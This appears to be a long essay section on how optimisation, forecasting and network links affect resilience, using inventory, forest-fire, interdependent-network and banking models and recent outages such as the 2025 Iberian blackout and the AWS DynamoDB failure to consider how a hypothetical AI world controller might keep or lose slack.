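Suppose the safety stock is full when a fire stops deliveries for one day, and customers want 500 units that day. The warehouse with 700 units can supply everyone and has 200 left. The one with 70 units runs out in less than three and a half hours and leaves customers 430 units short. Nobody had stored the 700 units in case of a fire. They were the kind of buffer that Perrow describes as available by luck in loosely coupled systems, and better forecasts removed most of them.

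A good planner would include stoppages in its calculation. Suppose a one-day stoppage every ten years would leave 430 units missing, each missing unit causes a loss of $10, and storing a unit costs $2 a year. Each of the first 430 extra units in store would save an average of $1 a year, less than its storage cost, so the planner would not keep it. If the product were a medicine and each missing unit caused a loss of $1,000, each of those extra units would save $100 a year and the planner would keep it. Better forecasting therefore doesn't force a planner to give up slack that its calculation shows it needs, and the danger comes from stoppages that nobody has included.

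Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña (2026), in *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and non-normal forecast errors*, list several conditions for the formula to work, including that the errors average zero, are uncorrelated from one period to the next, and are not dominated by a few enormous ones. About half of the 153 products they examined from a consumer goods company had strongly correlated errors, so a forecast that was too low one week was likely to be too low the next. The average correlation in this group was 0.35. If daily errors in the warehouse example had the same correlation, and it faded steadily over the following days, the warehouse would need about 960 units instead of 700.

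Their own method allows for such problems. In a simulation of 2025, it reduced the company's average stock by 9.9 percent without significantly reducing the share of demand that the company met. But they had left 2020 out of the data because the pandemic caused extreme forecast errors that year, and they had left out variation in delivery times because it accounted for less than 4 percent of total variance at this company. Both choices make sense for planning an ordinary year, but the simulation doesn't show how the company would cope with another year like 2020 after removing a tenth of its stock.

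Inaccurate forecasts can also hide a useful buffer. *Accuracy Is Not Service* (2026) compared forecasting methods on products that customers order only occasionally. In the industrial data, the more accurate methods tended to give worse service, while in another dataset, where months without orders were rare, they tended to give better service. The methods that met the service target in the industrial data forecast too much demand and needed 1.2 to 1.5 times as much stock as a simple baseline method. A controller with unbiased forecasts would have to add such a buffer deliberately. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* notes that demand forecasts "are not a decision rule by themselves", and that a firm's stock must also reflect its attitude to risk.

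### Firebreaks where the planner expects sparks

A system can handle the problems its designers expected very well and others very badly. Carlson and Doyle call this *Highly Optimized Tolerance* and illustrate it with a simple model of a forest. Each square of a grid contains a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one square, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterwards. A planner knows how likely the spark is to land on each square and wants the highest possible yield.

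If the planner scatters trees at random, the yield falls once the forest is so dense that most trees form a single connected cluster. A planner that arranges the trees can plant more densely by leaving rows of empty squares as firebreaks. On a 32-by-32 grid, Carlson and Doyle obtained yields above 0.9. The best designs concentrated firebreaks where sparks were most likely.

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) worked out the best patch sizes in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*. If p is the chance of a spark in a certain place, the area of the patch there should be proportional to

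p^(−2/3)

Where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, patches should be 100 times larger, so the rarest fires are also the largest. In this model, fires at least ten times as large are only about 32 times rarer. Very large fires would be far less common if fire sizes followed a bell curve.

Such a forest is fragile because its firebreaks are placed to suit one forecast of where sparks will fall. If sparks start to fall evenly, many will land in the large patches, and large fires will become more common than small ones. One tree growing in a firebreak can also let a fire through to the next patch.

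Better forecasts make the problem worse because they let a planner leave less slack. Carlson and Doyle point out that a planner who knew exactly where the next spark would land could leave that square empty, plant all the rest, and lose nothing. But if the forecast were wrong by even one square, the whole forest would burn.

Carlson and Doyle say that their model is "at best remotely connected with forest management". Large fires are also much more common in real forests than in the model. But Carlson and Doyle see the same combination of strength and fragility in engineered systems. Power grids, for example, withstand most disturbances, but small events occasionally cause enormous blackouts. Manheim adds that engineers optimise resilience itself. They choose the cheapest backups that will cope with the faults they expect, which leaves the system exposed to other faults.

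### A planner that fears large fires

Newman and colleagues reply that the large fires result from the planner's goal. A planner who cares only about the average yield will accept a small chance of losing nearly everything. They compare this to a gambler who has a 60 percent chance of winning each bet and doubles the stake with each win. Staking everything each time gives the highest average return, but the chance of having nothing left after ten bets is 99.4 percent. A gambler who stakes a fifth of the money each time earns less on average but can't lose everything in one bet.

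Newman and colleagues therefore gave the planner an aversion to large losses. If s is the share of the forest that burns, the planner values the result at

u(s) = (1 − s)^α / α

When α is 1, the planner cares only about the average. When α is −3, losing 90 percent of the forest is about 143 times as bad as losing half of it, so the planner makes the largest patches smaller, and the chance of a fire that burns nearly everything falls towards zero.

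Even the most cautious of these planners gave up less than 2 percent of the average yield for this protection. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the average yield was 0.904 for the planner who cared only about the average, 0.900 when α was −3, and 0.888 when α was −5. Newman and colleagues warn that the loss could be larger in other models, such as one where firebreaks take up more land.

Their result is a strong objection to the idea that optimisation always produces fragile systems. A world controller that weighed disasters heavily enough would keep slack because it was optimising. But the calculation assumed that the planner was right about where sparks would fall. Newman and colleagues expected the cautious design to cope better with wrong forecasts and faulty firebreaks too, because its largest patches are smaller, but they did not test this. And if the planner were certain that no spark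 could land in some part of the forest, it would build no firebreaks there, however heavily it weighed disasters.

### Pressure to use up the margin

Caution may not last if somebody always has another use for the spare capacity. According to the safety researcher David Woods's law of stretched systems, people soon use any improvement to run a system harder, until it is again working at its limit. A hospital that learns to forecast admissions might fill 95 percent of its beds instead of 85. It would treat more patients but have fewer free beds after a train crash.

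Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras and their colleagues found something similar in models of power grids. In these models, demand grows a little every year, and engineers strengthen the lines that fail in blackouts. Growing demand gradually uses up the new capacity, and the grid settles into a state in which blackouts of all sizes occur. In some versions, preventing small blackouts makes large ones more frequent.

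Martin, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks*, simulated an economy in which each firm needs inputs that spoil and have no substitutes. Random problems reduce the output of individual firms, and stocks of inputs keep the shortages from spreading. The economy kept running when stocks were above a critical level, but below that level a large economy was almost certain to collapse eventually, even though no shock hit the whole economy at once.

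Martin and colleagues argue that competition and the cost of storage push firms towards this critical level, but their simulation doesn't include those pressures. It also leaves out prices, which might discourage some use of scarce goods. Total output fluctuated more and more as stocks approached the critical level, which would give a controller one kind of warning. But below that level small disturbances still died out, so a test with a small disturbance could give false reassurance.

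Evidence from real supply chains partly supports this picture. Martin and colleagues cite a study of French firms during the pandemic, which found that those with little stock or few alternative suppliers lost substantially more output than the others. They also cite research which found that gas storage policies were central to limiting the damage in Austria and Germany when Russian gas supplies became uncertain in 2022. Neither example establishes how much slack would have been best, since larger stocks also cost money in years without a crisis.

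Some firms add slack after a shock. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, the carmaker Toyota had suppliers store two to six months' worth of computer chips. When chips ran short in early 2021, Toyota kept producing while several rivals cut output, although it had to make large cuts later that year. So firms can resist the pressure to economise, at least while they remember why they need the stock.

A world controller would have no rivals to drive it out of business for keeping larger reserves, but it might still have good reasons to economise. If it cared about people, it could spend the money for an idle power station on treating the sick, and give stored grain to people who were hungry now. If it judged its regional copies by their results, those that kept the least stock would look best in every year without an accident.

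Rivalry can even create slack that a single planner would leave out. In *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011) divided the model forest among different numbers of owners, each caring only about the trees on their own land. Lightning was most likely in one corner. A single owner built nearly all the firebreaks there and filled most of the rest with trees. With four owners, the three outside that corner built firebreaks too, partly because they couldn't rely on their neighbour to stop a fire.

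Vorobeychik and colleagues then moved the centre of the lightning to a random place. Forests with between 16 and 1,024 owners coped much better with the change than the forest with one owner, because their firebreaks were spread more evenly. In many of the settings they tried, forests with fewer than 256 owners also did nearly as well as the single owner's forest under the original lightning.

But large fires became more common as the number of owners grew. When there were 4,096 owners and planting was free, each had only four squares, too few for a firebreak to be worthwhile except where the risk was very high. Nearly everyone planted trees without considering the danger to others, and the total yield fell almost to zero. A single controller would avoid that outcome. It could also copy the evenly spread firebreaks of the middle-sized forests, but only deliberately, because its own forecast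 would lead it to put them in one corner.

### How much a controller should doubt its forecasts

A controller that feared disasters and had no rivals could still run down its slack if it trusted its forecasts too much. In the warehouse example, suppose the controller has the better forecasts, with a daily error of 10 units, and wants to run out in no more than one delivery period in 1,000. If its model is always right, it needs about 93 units. If it thinks that any nine-day period has a 1 percent chance of conditions so unfamiliar that its errors will be ten times larger, it needs about 385 units, four times as many.

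The same doubt makes little difference to a controller that cares less about rare failures. If it accepted running out in one period in 100, allowing for unfamiliar conditions would raise its stock only from 70 units to about 75. A controller therefore preserves much slack only if it both allows for unfamiliar conditions and is cautious about rare failures.

The controller may also have good reason to doubt its model less. A century contains about 4,000 nine-day periods. If none brought unfamiliar conditions, the controller might reasonably lower its estimate of their chance in any one period from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 4,000. To keep the risk of running out at 1 in 1,000, it would then need only about 94 units, almost as few as if its model were always right. Unlike organisations that ignore evidence by accepting warning signs as normal, this controller would have used all its evidence,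 yet it could still be unprepared.

Better forecasts would probably lead to less slack unless the controller deliberately chose otherwise, because it would no longer need most of the stock that people keep against ordinary forecast errors. Losing that stock would matter little if those errors were the only danger, but it also happens to protect against other dangers. To replace that protection, the controller could set minimum stocks that did not depend on its latest forecasts. For example, it could require every region to store enough food for a year, even if it expected good harvests.

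The minimum stock could depend on how much damage a shortage would do and how long recovery would take, which may be easier to estimate than the chance of something nobody has imagined. The controller would still have to decide which goods to store, and it might run out of one it had never thought essential. Newman and colleagues' forest model suggests that protecting against the largest losses can reduce output by less than 2 percent, but nobody has made a comparable estimate for the world economy.

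## When connections absorb shocks and when they spread them

Regions need less slack if they can share it. But the links that let one region help another can also spread shocks between them. Since about 2000, economists and physicists have built mathematical models of when each effect is stronger. The models' results differ mainly because they are based on different assumptions about what a link does.

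### Two regions that share their reserves

Suppose two regions each store 60 tonnes of grain, and each has a 10 percent chance per year of a bad harvest that leaves it 100 tonnes short. On its own, a region would run out about once every ten years. If the two share their stocks, their combined 120 tonnes can cover a bad harvest in either region. They run out only when both harvests fail in the same year, which happens about once a century if the harvests are independent.

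The economists Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale made a similar case for banks in 2000. *Financial Contagion Revisited* (2017) summarises their model, in which four banks that are all linked to each other are more robust than four banks with only some of those links.

Sharing food between regions can do harm when one region's loss is very large. If two regions each have 60 tonnes in reserve and one loses 200 tonnes, dividing the loss equally leaves each 40 tonnes short. Without sharing, one region is 140 tonnes short and the other has enough. Sharing cuts the total shortage from 140 tonnes to 80, which is better if people can get by on a little less food. But if a region collapses as soon as its stocks run out, both regions collapse instead of one.

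### Two networks that need each other

In the grain example, each region can manage without the other in a normal year. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, studied a stronger kind of link, in which a part stops working as soon as its partner does. Their example is a power network whose stations need computers to control them, and a communication network whose computers need electricity. Each station depends on one computer, which depends on that same station. A station or computer also stops working if it is cut off from the largest connected cluster in its own network.

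Suppose some power stations fail, and their computers fail too. The losses break the power network into pieces, and every station outside the largest piece fails (stage 1). The computers that relied on those stations stop, which breaks up the communication network, and the computers outside its largest piece fail (stage 2). More stations then fail because they have lost their computers, and the damage passes back and forth between the two networks until a stage causes no further failures or nothing is left.

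A single random network with an average of k links per node keeps a large connected cluster as long as more than 1/k of its nodes remain. Two such networks that depend on each other need a larger share:

2.4554/k

With four links per node, a single network falls apart after losing 75 percent of its nodes, while the coupled pair collapses after losing about 39 percent (1 − 2.4554/4). The single network shrinks gradually towards nothing, but the pair still has about 31 percent of its nodes working just before it collapses and none just after.

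Buldyrev and colleagues' equations give the following cascades for two initial losses, one on each side of the threshold:

| Stage | Nodes still working after an initial loss of 35% | Nodes still working after an initial loss of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 65% | 60% |
| 1 | 59% | 53% |
| 2 | 51% | 43% |
| 3 | 48% | 39% |
| 5 | 47% | 34% |
| 10 | 46% | 27% |
| 15 | 46% | 0% |

The second cascade slows down in the middle, so an observer at stage 8 might think that the worst was over.

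A single network withstands random failures better if a few of its nodes have very many links. When two networks are coupled, this same pattern makes them more fragile, because a well-connected node in one may depend on a poorly connected node in the other.

The model leaves out repairs, spare supplies and partial dependence. A real power station doesn't usually shut down the moment one computer fails. But a laboratory experiment has produced the kind of sudden collapse the model predicts. Gross, Volotsenko and colleagues (2024), in *The microscopic origin of abrupt transitions in interdependent systems*, stacked two thin layers of a material that can superconduct, or carry current without resistance. Current linked the parts within each layer, and heat passing between the layers made each depend on the other. Just below a critical current, the resistance stayed nearly constant for up to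 thousands of seconds and then suddenly dropped to zero, although single interactions in the material take a microsecond or less. In small samples, which produced too little heat to couple the layers strongly, the change was gradual.

The experiment confirms that strong mutual dependence can cause sudden change in a real system, but it doesn't measure how strongly power and communication networks depend on each other. *From Interdependent Networks to Two-Interactions Physical Systems* (2025) adds that enough heat might create the same dependence within a single superconducting network.

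### How far dependencies reach

Buldyrev and colleagues paired nodes at random, so a node could depend on one anywhere in the other network. In *The mechanistic origin of branching-driven nucleation in abrupt phase transitions*, Xue, Gao and colleagues (2026) varied how far apart dependent nodes could be. They simulated a square grid in which each node has links to its four neighbours and depends on one other node at most r steps away.

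When r was below 8, the grid broke down gradually as the initial damage increased, but from 8 upwards it collapsed suddenly. Damage built up slowly in one small area until it formed a hole, which then spread across the whole grid. When dependencies reached across the entire grid, damage built up everywhere at once, with no separate spreading stage before the collapse. The grid could withstand more initial damage in this case than when r was just above 8.

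A controller could try to contain a growing hole by isolating the area around it. It could not do this if the damage were everywhere, because there would be no boundary to cut along. If every region depended on the same central controller, that dependence would be of the far-reaching kind.

Size matters too. Dilmoney, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks*, studied coupled networks exactly at the threshold, where each failure causes one more on average. A cascade may die out by chance, but every failure makes the remaining network more fragile, so one that lasts long enough speeds up. Epidemics do the opposite, because they run out of people to infect. If n nodes fail at the start in a network of N nodes, the chance of collapse depends on

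n³/N

A network 1,000 times larger therefore needs only ten times as many initial node failures to have the same chance of collapse. This is a reason to worry about joining the whole world into one system, but it applies only at the threshold. In a network well below the threshold, each failure causes fewer than one more on average, and the cascade soon stops.

### Links that carry load

Links between power grids often let one grid take over load from another, which is different from needing the other grid to work at all. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, modelled load as grains of sand that land on random nodes. When a node holds as many grains as it has links, it topples and passes one grain along each link, which may make its neighbours topple too.

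One study simulated two networks of 2,000 nodes. Each node had three links within its own network and, with probability p, one link to the other. Raising p from 0.001 to about 0.075 reduced the chance that a cascade would topple more than half of a given network by about 70 percent, because some of the load went to the neighbouring network, which usually absorbed it. Above 0.075 the chance rose again, because load sent to the neighbour returned more easily and more of the neighbour's own cascades crossed over.

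This optimum applies only to large cascades in one network. Small cascades became more common with every increase in p, and so did very large ones across the two networks combined. These joint cascades grew mainly because the new links let the system carry more load. When Brummitt and colleagues redirected existing links instead of adding new ones, the largest joint cascades hardly grew.

Separate owners would also disagree about how many links to build. When one network had three internal links per node and the other had four, the first did best with p at about 0.05 and the second at about 0.3. A world controller could settle this disagreement and take into account the joint cascades that neither owner had a reason to prevent. But it would still have to decide how many small failures to accept in return for fewer large ones.

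Sand in the model doesn't move the way electric current does, so the value 0.075 can't be used to design a grid. But Brummitt and colleagues got a similar result when they ran simulations on maps of two real grids in the southeastern United States, which are connected by eight lines. Adding links made the largest cascades within an individual grid smaller.

### Small and large losses in finance

In Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, the links are loans between banks. Each of n banks expects an income of a and owes v to outside creditors, such as depositors, whom it must pay before other banks. One bank then suffers a loss. If the loss is smaller than

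n(a − v)

which is all the banks' spare money put together, a network in which every bank lends equally to every other is the safest. If the loss is larger, that network is among the worst, and every bank in it fails. Groups of banks with only weak links between them then do better.

Suppose ten banks each expect an income of 65 and owe 60 to outsiders, which leaves 5 to spare. They also owe each other large sums, and a failing bank can't raise money by selling its long-term investments. The threshold is 10 × 5 = 50. The model gives these results for a loss just below it and one just above:

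| Arrangement | Loss of 45 | Loss of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten banks linked | 1 bank fails, outsiders lose nothing | 10 banks fail, outsiders lose 10 |
| Two separate groups of five | 5 banks fail, outsiders lose 20 | 5 banks fail, outsiders lose 35 |
| The stricken bank cut off from the rest | 1 bank fails, outsiders lose 40 | 1 bank fails, outsiders lose 55 |

Cutting off the stricken bank protects the other banks by leaving its depositors and other outside creditors with nearly the whole loss. If the banks were regions, the people of the stricken region would bear that loss. A controller that cared about everyone might therefore hesitate to isolate a region even when doing so was safest for the world.

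These results depend on banks failing outright when they can't pay. Acemoglu and colleagues note that when effects are linear, so that gains and losses cancel out, linking banks in a ring is as stable as linking them in any other regular pattern. This suggests that a region able to run at reduced capacity would spread less trouble than one that stopped altogether.

Elliott, Golub and Jackson (2012), in *Financial Networks and Contagion*, kept the shock the same and varied the number of partners each organisation had. They simulated 100 organisations that owned shares in each other. Other organisations owned half of each one, and an organisation failed if it lost more than 7 percent of its value. The shock made one organisation's own assets worthless. When organisations had three or fewer partners on average, fewer than 20 percent failed. Many more failed when the average was between 5 and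 15, but the number of failures fell again when it was higher.

A rough calculation explains why. An organisation that gets half of its value from d equal partners loses 50/d percent of that value when one partner becomes worthless. With 5 partners it loses 10 percent, which is enough to make it fail, but with 20 it loses 2.5 percent and survives. Organisations with only one or two partners fail even more easily, but the network is then in small pieces, so failures can't spread far.

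An intermediate number of links is therefore the most dangerous in the shareholding model, whereas Brummitt and colleagues found that it could be the safest in the sand model. This is because a few links in the sand model carry away excess load, while a few links in the shareholding model expose an organisation to heavy losses from each partner. A controller that gradually connected the world's regions might make them safer at first or take them through a dangerous middle stage, depending on the kind of link it built.

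Elliott and colleagues' result is compatible with Acemoglu and colleagues' because the collapse of one organisation among 100 is a fairly small shock, which a dense network can absorb. Separation also has some of the same benefits in both models. When organisations in Elliott and colleagues' model held shares mainly within their own sector, individual sectors became more vulnerable, but cascades through the whole economy became less likely.

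Some later work suggests such cascades require special conditions. *General Equilibrium Amplification and Crisis Vulnerability* (2025) cites a finding by the economists Paul Glasserman and Peyton Young that losses passed directly from bank to bank usually do limited damage unless the shock is very large or the network very dense. Acemoglu and colleagues object that Glasserman and Young's model implicitly limits the size of the shock.

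*The U.S. Interconnection Queue System* (2026) applies similar models to companies waiting to connect new power plants to the American grid. Groups of projects share the cost of upgrades, so if one withdraws, the others may have to pay more and may withdraw too. The paper proposes that the whole system collapses only if projects both depend heavily on shared costs and are highly exposed to cost increases. If so, a controller could keep many links and still prevent a collapse by giving each part enough margin to absorb shocks.

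### Stopping a cascade while it spreads

In all these models, the network's design stays fixed while failures spread through it. A controller that saw the whole network could change it during the cascade. In the banking example, the controller could keep all ten banks linked after a loss of 45 and cut off the bank that took the loss after a loss of 60. It would have to know the size of the loss before the money moved.

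It would also have better reasons to intervene than any single bank. Like firms that spend too little on resilience, banks ignore the harm they do to anyone beyond their immediate creditors, as Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2013) point out in an earlier version of their paper.

Elliott and colleagues describe how a regulator could choose whom to rescue. In their model, organisations fail in waves, and each wave after the first brings down organisations that would have survived without the earlier failures. The regulator can stop the cascade by preventing every failure in one wave. Sometimes saving a single organisation is enough, which the regulator can check by rerunning the model without that organisation's failure. But the waves depend on asset values, and when many organisations are close to failing at once, a small change in prices can greatly change which ones fail in each wave.

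The slow phase of a cascade is the best time to act. Zhou, Bashan and colleagues (2012), in *Simultaneous first and second order percolation transitions in interdependent networks*, suggested that understanding this phase might help people prevent collapses. Suppose that in this phase 100 nodes fail in each step, and each failure causes one more on average. If the controller saves one in ten of the threatened nodes, each failure causes only 0.9 more on average, and after ten steps only about 35 nodes fail per step. If it waits until each failure causes 1.5 more, it has to save at least a third of the threatened nodes just to stop the cascade from growing.

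Power engineers have an emergency method called controlled islanding. *Controlled Islanding via Weak Submodularity* (2018) describes how operators disconnect selected lines to divide an unstable grid into smaller, self-contained ones, which they can reconnect later. Each island needs roughly as much generation as demand, and its generators must run in step with each other.

There is very little time to split a failing grid into islands. In a simulated cascade in *A New Index based on Power Splitting Indices for Predicting Proper Time* (2023), a faulty line disconnected and 12 more followed. The grid lost two generators 0.6 seconds after the first disconnection, and more lines within another 0.8 seconds. Splitting the grid at the right moment prevented the collapse. No human operator could work out where to cut in that time, but a fast controller might, especially if it had done most of the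 calculation beforehand. According to *Spectral matrix methods for partitioning power grids* (2010), operators can decide very quickly if they already know the smallest set of lines that would separate an island. The review *Machine Learning Applications in Cascading Failure Analysis in Power Systems* (2023) describes research that has also used machine learning to speed up the choice.

Splitting a grid into islands remains difficult even when it's done quickly. *Improved Spectral Clustering for Multi-Objective Controlled Islanding of Power Grid* (2017) calls islanding a last chance to keep the grid running, and warns that disconnecting lines gives the grid a great shock even when operators do everything right. Finding the best division of a real grid is a hard mathematical problem, and restoring the grid afterwards takes a long time. *A Hybrid Submodular Optimization Approach to Controlled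 Islanding with Post-Disturbance Stability Guarantees* (2023) points out that operators may have to split an island again if its lines can't carry the new flows.

The controller would also have to decide when a disturbance was serious enough to justify splitting the grid. *Optimization-based Islanding of Power Networks using Piecewise Linear AC Power Flow* (2013) lists possible warning signs, such as inconsistent measurements or equipment close to its limits, but leaves open what evidence should trigger a split. Acting on a false alarm could black out a region that relied on imported power, but if the controller waited for certainty, the cascade might finish before it acted. *A Spectral Representation of Power Systems with Applications to Adaptive Grid Partitioning* (2021) mentions a milder proposal to rearrange the grid during an emergency into blocks connected only by single lines, instead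 of separating it completely.

Islanding works on power lines because a disconnected line can no longer pass on an overload. Dependence is harder to cut, because a power station that needs a computer will stop whether the computer fails or the controller disconnects the two, unless the station has another way to run, such as manual controls. In the cascade that began with a loss of 40 percent, switching every station to manual control after stage 1 would have kept 53 percent of the stations working, while switching after stage 5 would have kept 34 percent. Either switch would require manual controls installed beforehand.

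## What recent outages and AI experiments show

On 28 April 2025, automatic devices cut Spain and Portugal off from the rest of Europe's power grid, and the blackout there did not spread further. The nearest evidence on how a world controller might fail comes from outages like this and from experiments that compare one AI agent with a team of agents. An outage can be a normal accident, a common-mode failure, or the result of a hazard that people knew about and left alone, as Perrow said of Fukushima. Real outages often combine more than one of these.

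### The Iberian blackout

The Iberian blackout left nearly 60 million people without electricity, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) calls the blackout Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

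Voltage tends to rise when power lines carry little power. Operators hold it down by absorbing reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth in a grid without doing useful work. Power plants and devices called shunt reactors absorb it.

Power and frequency began to swing half an hour before the Iberian blackout. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that a faulty inverter control caused the first swings, shortly after 12:03, and that more followed at 12:19. Spanish and French operators used their agreed procedure, which included reducing exports to France and switching on more lines in southern Spain. The swings died down, but each line now carried less power, so the voltage rose. Staff had also disconnected some of the shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, while the swings were pushing it down. These reactors had to be reconnected by hand, and at 12:32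 only about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was back in use.

ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) gives the sequence that followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and Spain loses 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (about 725 megawatts) |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect (about 930 megawatts) |
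| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | Protective devices cut the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, stops carrying power, and the collapse is complete |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected to protect themselves. As the frequency fell, automatic defences began to cut off customers. Cutting off customers is the right response to a shortage of power, but it could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. It may even have made things worse, because lines that serve fewer customers carry less power. The operators at Three Mile Island had a similar problem, since the right action there also depended on the kind of accident.

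The panel found no single cause. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage. Some conventional plants absorbed less than the rules required and faced no penalty. Spain let the voltage on its 400-kilovolt lines reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little room before plants disconnected. Protective devices at many plants also had unsuitable settings. The transformer near Granada disconnected when the voltage on the main grid was only about 418 kilovolts.

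Most of this fits Perrow's description of a normal accident. The fix for one problem helped to cause another, several failures combined in a way Europe had not seen before, and the collapse took 27 seconds. But the narrow margin and the manual switches were already known, and some plants were not following the rules, so Hopkins could fairly call part of it bad management. A superintelligent controller would probably have done much better. It could have checked every plant's settings beforehand, whereas the investigators struggled to get good data from several Spanish companies even afterwards. If it thought a thousand times faster than a person, the 19 seconds between the first and second disconnections would also have been like about five hours, though it would have needed automatic switches to act in that time.

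The cascade stopped at the French border because protective devices detected that the two grids had fallen out of step and disconnected the lines between them. A small area of France briefly lost power.

According to ENTSO-E (2025), operators restored a line from France to Spain at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, and Spain's link with Morocco at 13:04. By about 13:30, several Spanish hydroelectric plants were starting up without outside power. Portugal had to begin without outside help, and its two plants that could start unaided failed at first, succeeding only at 16:11 and 17:26. A line from Spain sped up the work from 18:36. Portugal restored its transmission grid by 00:22, more than three hours before Spain, even though Spain had received outside help earlier.

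A world controller would have no neighbouring grid to draw on, but its own regions could help each other in the same way if each could disconnect and run alone. France could help because its grid still worked, not because it had a different owner. The blackout is better evidence for loose coupling than for divided authority. Divided authority would matter more if a mistake by a single controller could disable both grids at once.

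### An empty address record at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing services to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, programs in its Northern Virginia region could no longer connect to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services need. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that automated processes had erased the database's address.

Programs look up such addresses in the internet's naming system. DynamoDB uses so many machines that AWS updates the addresses automatically. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a plan that lists which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put these plans into effect. They run independently in separate locations, so that the others can carry on if one fails. On that night they interacted as follows:

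1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and began to apply it, but ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied the latest one.
3. The first Enactor, still relying on its earlier check, replaced the latest plan with its own old one.
4. The second Enactor started a routine clean-up of very old plans and deleted the one that was now in use.
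5. DynamoDB's address record was then empty, and the system was in such an inconsistent state that no Enactor could apply a new plan.

Engineers found the source of the problem after 50 minutes and restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the outage continued. The system that manages AWS's physical servers has to check in with each of them every few minutes, using DynamoDB. Without these checks, it had gradually lost control of the servers. When it tried to regain control of them all, its attempts expired before it could finish, new attempts joined the queue, and it stopped making progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers reduced the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, which took until 5:28 in the morning.

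A backlog of network updates then left new servers without working connections. Automatic health checks wrongly classified this as equipment failure and removed healthy machines from service, until engineers turned off part of that response at 9:36 a.m. Most services had recovered by 2:20 p.m., fourteen and a half hours after the outage began.

The boundaries between regions gave some protection. Customers could still use copies of their data kept in other regions, and servers already running in Virginia kept going. But some unnoticed connections crossed the boundaries. Redshift, a data analysis service, rejected one type of login in every region because a defect made it rely on a system in Virginia. AWS's customer support centre switched to another region as planned, but then locked customers out. Its designers had prepared for the account system to stop responding, but instead it returned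 wrong information. Outside Amazon, the messenger Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

This is about as clear a normal accident as real events provide. Backup copies and regular clean-ups are both sensible precautions, but together they caused the damage. Programmers know this type of flaw as a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. A more capable designer might have found it. But engineers outside the automation had to restore the system, and a world controller whose reasoning had failed in this way would need something that could act without it.

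AWS then turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix them. Other regions probably had the same flaw, but triggering it took such unlucky timing that only one region failed.

A shared flaw is far more dangerous when it can cause failures without any special timing. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines, banks and hospitals. This was a common-mode failure because all the computers ran the same software and received the same file. CrowdStrike withdrew the file in less than 90 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers one by one. Sending the update to a small group first would have prevented most of the damage.

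### The outages of November 2026

Several large American systems failed within a few days of each other in November 2026. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 12 November. Its *Post Incident Report* (2026) blames a hidden defect in servers that handle email traffic. Three ordinary conditions together exposed the defect: maintenance had reduced capacity, the servers had taken on traffic from the chat service Teams, and North America was at its busiest. Microsoft says this combination would have been harmless without the defect. Walker (2026) adds in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that the load overwhelmed servers as they tried to recover. Endicott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* that a system that should have contained the trouble also failed.

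*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a defect from a July update caused an outage in 74 countries. This was another normal accident, and it shows that a flaw can stay hidden for months. A controller that introduced such an update in one new region each month would have installed it in about five regions before anything went wrong.

The next day, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for about five hours (CBS News, *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026). The FAA blamed a flood of data from two sites. Early findings pointed to a contractor's work on old equipment (Berger and Rose, *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*, 2026). If they are right, the hazard was at least partly known, since people already knew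 the equipment was old. The FAA could make everyone safe by keeping aircraft on the ground, but an AI system running the world could not pause the food supply for long.

AI may have contributed indirectly to some of that month's other failures. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked outages at banks and the National Security Agency to botched repairs of software flaws. AI had been finding flaws faster than staff could test the repairs. Bank of America had 3,000 employees working on the repairs and had hired 1,000 contractors. But the engineer Liz Fong-Jones told Walker that the outages were ordinary cascading failures, unrelated to AI-written code. People sent the monitoring service Downdetector almost 6 million problem reports that week, the most in any week that year, but it counted only three major outages in 30 days,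 fewer than the typical five.

If Warner's office is right, these outages are real examples of repairs that created new dangers. A world controller could test repairs much faster than bank staff can. It might also face fewer attackers, which would give it more time for each repair.

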